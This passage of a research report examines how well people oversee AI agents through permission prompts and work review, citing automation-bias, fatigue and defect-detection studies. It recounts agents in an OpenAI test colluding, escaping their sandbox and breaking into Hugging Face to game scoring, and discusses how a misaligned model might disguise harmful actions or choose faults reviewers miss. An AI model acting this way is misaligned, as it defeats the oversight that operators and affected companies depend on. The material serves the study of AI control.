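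### Evidence from other work

Measurements outside software are scarce. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two products of the search company Perplexity: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, which carries out tasks. In matched sessions that began with nearly identical requests, Computer worked alone for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. The paper estimates that a task took 36 minutes with Computer and 269 minutes for a person who had only Search, and that Computer cut the cost by 94%.

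If those estimates are right, a person who went back from the agent to the assistant would need about seven and a half times as long. That is a far greater loss than any of the software studies imply. But the data are the company's own, and the users chose which product to open. They may open Computer when they want a finished report and Search when they want only a quick answer, even if they type the same request.

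Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say* (2025) describes an office-work experiment in which people working with AI agents were 60% more productive, partly because they sent 23% fewer social messages. The experiment doesn't show how productive they would have been with an AI that only advised them.

Economic theory also predicts a loss. Ide and Talamàs (2023) modelled an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and more knowledgeable people handle the exceptions. In their model, total output is higher when AI can work autonomously than when it can only assist. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. In a firm that resembled the model, experts would therefore lose the most from restricting agents, and they are also the people best able to check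 an assistant's work.

### The cost in reviewers' time

Besides the lost output, somebody has to spend time approving actions. In an experiment by Yan, people took about 8 seconds to decide on each proposed action. At that speed, 1,000 actions take about 2.2 hours, and the 40 actions in the repair to the online shop's payment program would take just over five minutes.

The agent can spend longer waiting for a reviewer to notice its requests than the reviewer spends deciding on them. Suppose the reviewer is doing other work and takes five minutes on average to notice each request. The 40 requests in the payment repair would then hold up the agent for three hours and 20 minutes. If the operator exempted reading and testing, ten requests would remain and the delay would fall to 50 minutes. A reviewer who watches continuously avoids the delay but can't do much other work.

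Eight seconds is enough to read a short command. It is rarely enough to work out whether three new lines in a payment program are correct. The cost of closer examination rises quickly:

| Time per action | Reviewer's time for 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 1 minute | 16.7 hours |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours |

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each action would need more than two 40-hour weeks to review 1,000 actions. Few teams would accept a five-minute review every time an agent wants to read a file, so careful approval is realistic only for a small share of actions.

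Reviewing finished work needs far fewer decisions. If each task takes 40 actions, 1,000 actions make up 25 tasks. The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment spent 12.5 minutes on each task they solved with the agent, including writing instructions. At that rate, 25 tasks would take 5.2 hours. Half an hour per task is more plausible for code that handles customers' money, and would bring the total to 12.5 hours.

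At the firm that He and colleagues studied, each developer produced 44 pull requests in a month. Reading each one for 20 minutes would take nearly 15 hours, or about two working days, per developer. Before the order to double output, the same reading would have taken seven hours. Reviewing did not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

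## Do people check the actions they approve?

Requiring approval restrains a suspect model only if the person might refuse. Someone who approves an action without checking it closely enough that they might have refused is rubber-stamping. Psychologists were measuring how closely people check a machine's advice long before people had to approve a coding agent's commands.

### Automation bias

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with a computer's help to people who did so without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, describes the setup. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when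 a gauge moved into its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Skitka calls these errors of omission, because people fail to act when the machine doesn't alert them. On six other events, the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation. Students followed this bad advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Skitka calls these errors of commission, and only one student made none, while 23% made all six.

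The students followed the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They also remembered afterwards that the other instruments were accurate. Blind trust therefore doesn't explain these results, which suggests that warning people about a suspect model may not be enough to make them check its requests.

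The aid helped on the 88 events where it worked properly, so students who had it gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84. According to the summary of the 1999 paper, people without the aid did better, but in the NASA report they did better only on the events where the aid failed. An assistant could likewise improve a team's average work while making the team worse at noticing the assistant's mistakes.

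Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little. They concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Experts and novices were prone to both problems. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A developer who answers an agent's requests while working on something else is in the situation that produces complacency. This research predates coding agents and may understate how hard it is to check their actions, because a shell command is harder to read than a gauge.

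### Lost skill and approval fatigue

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, which she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and situational awareness they need to step in, so they are least prepared when their intervention is most needed.

When a suspect model loses its autonomy, the people who must now judge each action may have spent months letting it act alone. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. Some assume that the agent will do what its plan says, and some assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Theirs is a position paper, and it describes the evidence that AI agents erode people's skills as still emerging.

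Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many similar approval requests. It differs from automation bias, which comes from deference to the machine and can affect even the first request. Fatigue comes from repetition and would build up even if a colleague were making the requests. A tired reviewer may click "approve" only to get back to work, without having a view on whether the command is safe.

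Fatigue and automation bias can occur together, but they produce different patterns. If fatigue is the main problem, people will probably check well at first and get worse as the requests accumulate, and asking them less often should help. If automation bias is the main problem, they will probably approve many bad requests from the start.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about a model that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run. The post doesn't explain which users or what period the figure covers. Writers who think approval has become a formality often cite the figure, and the security newsletter Resilient Cyber took it as evidence that people were no longer a meaningful safety control. By August 2026 the rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's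 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve actions without checking them, because most requests are probably harmless. If all 40 actions in the repair to the online shop's payment program were sound, a person who studied each one carefully would approve all 40. Someone who refuses 7% of requests could be stopping every bad one or refusing at random. To tell whether someone is checking, an investigator has to know which requests deserved refusal.

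Anthropic's August post offers a better clue. Users reject only 3% of requests for individual permissions but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people evidently do object to some things. However, a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone.

Experienced users also seem to review fewer actions in advance and rely more on interrupting the agent. Resilient Cyber describes an Anthropic analysis in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This may be a sensible way to supervise a model that makes honest mistakes, but it is riskier with a suspect model, which may do something irreversible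 before anyone interrupts it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August post also describes an experiment in which the investigators did know the right answer. The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

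Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The post also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
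| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring consent from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Fatigue within the session can't account for most of the failures, because even at the early refusal rate, about 179 testers would have refused and 874 would still have approved. Automation bias could explain many of those approvals, as could habits that testers brought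 from earlier work with agents.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and destroying a file in a test environment did no real harm, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for attentive developers protecting their own work. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a misaligned model would have good reason to propose something less obvious, so the figure may be too high for well-disguised requests.

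Anthropic published these results to justify making its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The post gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't easily judge how obvious they were. In a response also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely. He also pointed out that the reviewer had let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it had largely stopped attacks that use hidden instructions.

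The reviewer's 89% also applies only to these commands. In the earlier Anthropic post, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions that the company's own agents had actually attempted. Some of those 52 were collected because an employee had refused permission, so people do sometimes catch such actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

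The August post adds some evidence from real use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

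### Overreach that looks helpful

A harmful request may not look dangerous. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people would stop an agent from going beyond its task. The 113 participants, who lived in the United States and didn't work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach. Each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient, amount or personal data involved.

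Participants used one of three permission designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

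The table shows the share of people who approved each overreaching action when asked. Under standing rules, the share includes only people whose own rule sent the request back to them.

| Overreaching action | Every action approved | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
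| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who had to approve every action therefore allowed 40% of the overreach. They accepted a phone call that looked like good service far more often than a public post saying they were away from home, so they were evidently reading at least some of the requests. But Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, whether or not it does harm. Someone who reads the offer of travel insurance and decides to buy it hasn't overlooked anything. Because the 40% includes considered decisions as well as careless ones, it doesn't measure how often people missed a danger.

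The same group's results show that an overall approval rate is a poor measure of how well people catch overreach. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreach. If only one request in 100 had been overreach, they would have approved about 94% of all requests, close to the rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, while still stopping 60% of the overreaching actions.

Yan's participants refused much more often than Anthropic's testers, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say firmly why. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, faced only 18 requests, and met overreach often enough to expect it, whereas the testers had to interpret commands and met one bad request among many. Approving a coding agent's actions one by one is closer to the testers' situation.

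Reducing the number of requests didn't make people stricter. When a model reviewed the actions first, participants made ten decisions, seven of them about overreach, but they approved slightly more of the overreach than people who made all 18. Supervising the day took a couple of minutes, which is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit over a longer session. But it suggests that people need more than a shorter list of requests to recognise overreach.

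### Why standing rules did worse

Standing rules gave the weakest protection of the three designs in Yan's experiment, even though they should avoid both fatigue and persuasion because people set them before the agent asks for anything. About 60% of the overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved every action. This difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, but the difference between standing rules and the model-reviewed design did not.

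The rules were weak mainly because most of them postponed the decision. The 35 participants in this group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, "allow" rules let through 15, and people approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. Participants also approved 24 of 56 requests for actions that they had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never take.

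The broad categories were part of the problem. The assistant had to spend money to book the requested ride to the airport, so a "never" rule for spending would have blocked useful work along with the lounge pass. "Never" rules did stop 11 required actions. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information. The task didn't require the assistant to read any, so a "never" rule would have blocked no useful work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and then approved 32 requests to read bank transactions or messages. When they chose "ask", they couldn't know that no legitimate request would come.

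It is unclear why people with standing rules approved more of what they saw. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling a similar, high level of control, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much overreach they had stopped. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, but only 16 people remained in the group.

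An operator can guard against later persuasion and inattention by forbidding a suspect model from taking an action, because if the model only has to ask first, the protection depends entirely on the answer it gets.

### How developers describe their own checking

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

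Many developers appear to check requests selectively. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to catch an honest mistake, but it works less well if a misaligned model can present a harmful action as a routine one that fits the task.

Deadlines can override these habits. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats past approvals as a person's settled preference, because it could grant permanent permission based on a week of approvals the person clicked while tired.

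Refusing requests can be confusing too. One interviewee who was debugging with Codex refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so it may over-represent people with strong views about permissions. It also can't show whether the 48% who say they read carefully would notice a dangerous command. Students in Skitka's experiment followed the aid even though they knew which instruments to trust.

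### When the prompt is missing or tells people nothing

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most describe actual harm, but some describe attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Where the reports show whether the user could recover, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

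Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, users had switched off the approval prompts and let the agent run every action without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't explain what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems. Most of these cases therefore provide little evidence of how well people read requests, because the users weren't receiving any. Users often switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

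Zhong and colleagues describe one Cursor user who deliberately turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection stayed off long after the duplicates were gone, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports can't show how often approval fails. People seldom publish reports of harmful commands they refused, and the collection covers only agents' use of files. Many cases also had several causes. The model's own errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software around the model to 218.

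The 31 uninformative prompts show that paying attention isn't always enough. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command often used to install a program. Like the tests in the payment repair, it runs whatever its file contains. Someone who read the whole request carefully still wouldn't know what they were approving unless they opened `setup.py` and understood the code.

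## Do people find hidden faults in an AI's work?

A permission prompt shows the reviewer a particular action to judge, but someone reviewing finished work has to discover whether anything is wrong with it, and where. The repair to the online shop's payment program might stop the double charges and pass every test but still mishandle refunds. That would be a silent defect, a fault that the available automatic checks miss. People who use a model only for suggestions face the same problem whenever they copy its code into a program.

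### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an AI coding agent and six short Python tasks each. The agent wrote one function per task. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it had a fault that made the checks fail. The code had to pass the checks before participants handed it over, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

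The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they left a defect in place as when they fixed one, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is sound.

Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so these figures don't show how much taking longer would help people find faults.

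The kind of fault also made a large difference to whether people fixed it. In one task, the agent had to merge overlapping bookings for a room. An extra character in its code caused back-to-back bookings to be merged too, and only one of 12 participants fixed this. In another task, the agent added up a gym member's charges but ignored refunds, and nine of 12 participants fixed that. Yet participants spent longer on the bookings task, an average of 8.7 minutes compared with 6.1 on the gym task. A misaligned model that could choose its faults would have reason to choose the kind people miss.

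### Where checking breaks down

Participants rarely skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks | Defect resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | No |
| Made further checks, but only general ones | 23 | No |
| Checked specific requirements, but not the faulty one | 5 | No |
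| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | No |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it | 4 | No |
| Found and repaired it through a targeted check | 26 | Yes |
| Found and repaired it another way | 2 | Yes |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to review its code. Neither was likely to expose the refund fault. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, because the balance should then be zero. Some participants left part of the checking to the agent, such as by asking it to handle unusual cases or write tests. If the model is suspect, that check relies on the same model the person is supposed to be checking.

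A reviewer who can refuse the work doesn't need to repair it. If a defect counts as caught whether or not it was repaired, participants caught 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%.

Reviewers might save time by reading a short statement of what the code should do instead of the code itself. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people judge such statements. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions that older OpenAI models had written. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. One incorrect assertion would have rejected valid results from a function that finds the items that two lists share.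 Only 10% of the people who saw it realised it was wrong.

Adding an AI-written explanation didn't improve participants' accuracy. When the explanation left out part of what the assertion required, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when they had no explanation. That difference may be due to chance, but the incomplete explanations made people significantly more confident. A suspect model's account of its own work could therefore reassure a reviewer without helping them find faults in the work.

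### Deceptive agents in other work

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks. Its 303 participants mostly had university degrees and used AI often. Each did three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and answering email, using agents that the researchers had compromised to mislead or harm their users. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual.

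Among people who had received only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, even counting those who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% could say correctly what was wrong. Across all participants, including those who received stronger warnings, 14.1% noticed something.

These percentages may understate how many people became suspicious at some point. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, perhaps because each person had three chances to notice one. Even by that count, most participants noticed no attack. The deception in this study came from outsiders' interference rather than the model's own aims, but a user looking at the finished work would find either kind about as hard to detect.

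### Does experience help?

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers who rated themselves as more skilled resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference, which suggests that knowing how to program matters more than experience of delegating to agents.

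The other experiments give less reason to rely on experts. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience predicted how well people judged assertions. Li and colleagues found that, among participants who saw only the disclaimer, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. On a task that involved assessing a job applicant's code, 9.1% of the professionals noticed something, compared with 13.5% of the others. On a task that involved choosing a software package, none of the professionals did, compared with 8.1% of the others.

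Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but assume that the agent is working as intended. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that expertise gave no protection is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The tasks also differed, since Dissanayake's participants needed programming skill to work out what a few lines of code would do, while Li's often needed to doubt the agent before their knowledge could help.

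### Does suspicion help?

People who use a restricted model may know why the operator restricted it. Dissanayake's participants had not been told that their agent was suspect, but they all saw it fail. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 (9%) when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful only briefly, and that a single success may restore their trust.

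However, those 11 tasks came from only six people. Fading suspicion also can't explain the whole drop to 9%. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if suspicion had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level. The six people may have been weaker reviewers, or the result may be a fluke.

Participants improved more clearly from the first round to the second, resolving ten of 36 silent defects (28%) and then 18 of 35 (51%). Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, participants more often checked the requirements that mattered and recognised a defect when they saw evidence of it, though they didn't check more often overall. One participant said that learning of a failure made them think there might be a trap in the questions. Practice could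 also explain the improvement, since no comparison group did both rounds without seeing its results.

Studies of human-written code show that reviewers find a fault more often when told what kind to look for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code with two security flaws. One flaw could write a user's password to a log file, and the other protected passwords with an outdated method. Of the reviewers given no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Of those asked to focus on security, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the code.

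Many people can't find a fault even after being told it exists. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers reviewed code that failed to check users' input properly. On the first attempt, 66 found the vulnerability. The researchers told the other 80 that there was one and asked them to look again, but only 20 found it. The remaining 60, or 41% of all the developers, never did.

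Developers were much more likely to find a familiar vulnerability. Some had received a version of the code open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which text that a user types runs as a database command. Including those who needed the warning, 65 of 80 found this vulnerability. Only 21 of 66 found a less familiar form of the same mistake. Several who missed it had mistaken an ordinary bug in the code for the vulnerability. A reviewer of a suspect model's work could likewise find an innocent mistake and stop looking.

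These results suggest that suspicion helps most when it directs people to a particular kind of fault. An operator whose model has falsely reported passing tests can tell reviewers to rerun the tests. If the only evidence is that the model seems to behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, reviewers have much less idea what to look for.

A sceptical habit may also help, but the evidence is mixed. In Li's study, people who said they relied on their own judgement noticed something wrong 19.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for all participants. People who trusted the agent little during the task noticed 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. But noticing something odd would lower trust, so this doesn't show that distrust came first. Trust measured before the tasks is better evidence, but the results conflict. Those who later noticed an attack had started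 with slightly lower trust on average, 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96. Yet when Li and colleagues divided participants into high-trust and low-trust groups, both noticed about 8% of the time.

More suspicion could also mean more false alarms. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study wrongly rejected 26% of the correct assertions. A reviewer with the same error rates who checked 100 changes, five of them faulty, would reject about 25 sound changes and only two or three of the faulty ones. The reviewer would then have to investigate each rejection or lose useful work.

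### What warnings do

Li and colleagues also compared three ways of warning people. The share of people who noticed was 8.6% with a disclaimer at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Only 24% of the disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer itself. The paper gives two sets of group sizes (roughly 100 people for each warning in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the exact differences are uncertain.

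The alert helped most when people could easily check the output. It raised the rate of noticing from 6% to 40% for a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from 8% to 15% for a comparison of travel options and from 9% to 15% for email. Even with a well-timed alert, three-quarters of people reported nothing unusual. An operator with a suspect model would struggle to provide such an alert, because software can't flag a bad output unless it can recognise one.

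Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the deception but saw reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system. One IT professional said the alert had improved their overall sense of safety. A notice that a model is under restriction could have the same effect if users assume that someone else is watching it.

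People may also think less of an AI but still be influenced by it about as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, which tends to tell users what they want to hear. Labels that explicitly warned of this tendency made people rate the AI as less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

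More specific information seems to work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI's manipulative tactics to its users. The interface reduced how far the AI shifted users' beliefs and lowered their trust in the AI's intentions. Both experiments concern persuasion in conversation, so neither shows whether a similar warning would help someone find a fault in code.

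### Reviewing a suspect model for months

None of these studies followed trained reviewers who knew that a particular model was suspect and checked its work for months. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Its 25 auditors knew that each project had an even chance of containing sabotage, but they did not do significantly better than chance at telling which ones did.

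Reviewers in a real team might do better than the participants in these experiments, because they would know their own program, could learn the model's habits and would face the consequences of any fault they missed. One of Dissanayake's participants admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant.

Other conditions would be worse for people reviewing a suspect model's work. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions in that experiment contained a fault, as did half of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues used. A suspect model might make hundreds of sound changes between harmful ones, or never make a harmful one, and reviewers would find it hard to stay suspicious for that long. They would also seldom get feedback like Dissanayake's participants got after three tasks, because a team usually learns that it missed a silent defect only when the defect causes trouble.

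## What could a misaligned model still do through the people who approve its work?

Turning an agent into an assistant limits a misaligned model's ability to do harm directly by running commands, using credentials or starting copies of itself. The model can still do harm through people who install its faulty code, rely on its analysis or follow its advice.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), for which they interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control. In one scenario, an agent escapes from its original environment and gathers resources by itself. In the other, an institution deploys a system legitimately, and the system gradually exceeds its role as its operators review its work less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Bollinger and colleagues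 wrote in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that the escape scenario needed capabilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated, while the gradual one needed only capabilities they already had.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag, and the test environment was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that couldn't do their tasks looked for ways to cheat.

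According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It began slowly and then accelerated:

- On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message in the store asking for help. More than 50 agents were posting there within hours.
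- By 9 July, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet.
- On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and shared them.
- Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the agents out.

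Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several clusters of machines. OpenAI discovered the break-in only after detecting suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

The agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they thought a scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR searched for agents that considered alerting a person and found only three to six, none of which did so.

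### Which steps would a person have seen?

All of this harm came from direct action, so the break-in is a good test of what each form of assistant would have shown to a person.

| Step | Suggestion-only mode | Per-action approval | Approval of finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange messages with other agents | Person would have to pass them on | Request to create an oddly named folder in the package store | Not shown |
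| Reach the internet | Person would have to exploit the flaw | Unusual requests to the package store | Not shown |
| Find and share credentials | Person would have to do both | Requests to search, log in and post | Not shown |
| Upload the malicious dataset | Person would have to upload it | Request to upload it | Not shown |
| Run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Person would have to run them | Request for each command | Not shown |
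| Submit an answer | Person submits it | Request to submit it | Answer shown for review |

Suggestion-only mode would almost certainly have prevented the attack. The model could have proposed every step, but a person would have had to log in with strangers' credentials and attack another company.

Per-action approval would have given people many chances to refuse. The first step was hard to recognise because agents needed permission to use the package store for ordinary installations, and the same permission let them leave messages there. Later steps were easier to recognise. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran an automated reviewer on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A person who paid attention could presumably have spotted many of them too.

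Approving 70,000 messages and files at eight seconds each would take one person about 156 hours, not counting the time to review commands. Few people could have paid attention for that long. Giving each agent a separate approver would make the work manageable, but each approver would see only a fragment of the attack. The person who approved a search for credentials might never learn that a different agent had used them.

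If a person had approved only the finished work, they would have seen nothing until the end. OpenAI's setup was already similar. Agents worked unattended in a closed environment, and a program, not a person, judged the result. The closed environment failed, and the break-in would have been over before anyone reviewed an answer. Reviewing an assistant's work only once it is finished therefore prevents direct harm only while the workspace contains the model.

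Approval by another copy of the model would have been a poor substitute for a person's. METR found that the agents' scruples rarely limited what they did, and more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined the attack. In one exception, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to private data, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

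The test conditions made the break-in more likely. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model trained to be highly persistent. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate in the test. Still, the behaviour wasn't unique to OpenAI. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had described similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

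### When investigators depend on a suspect model

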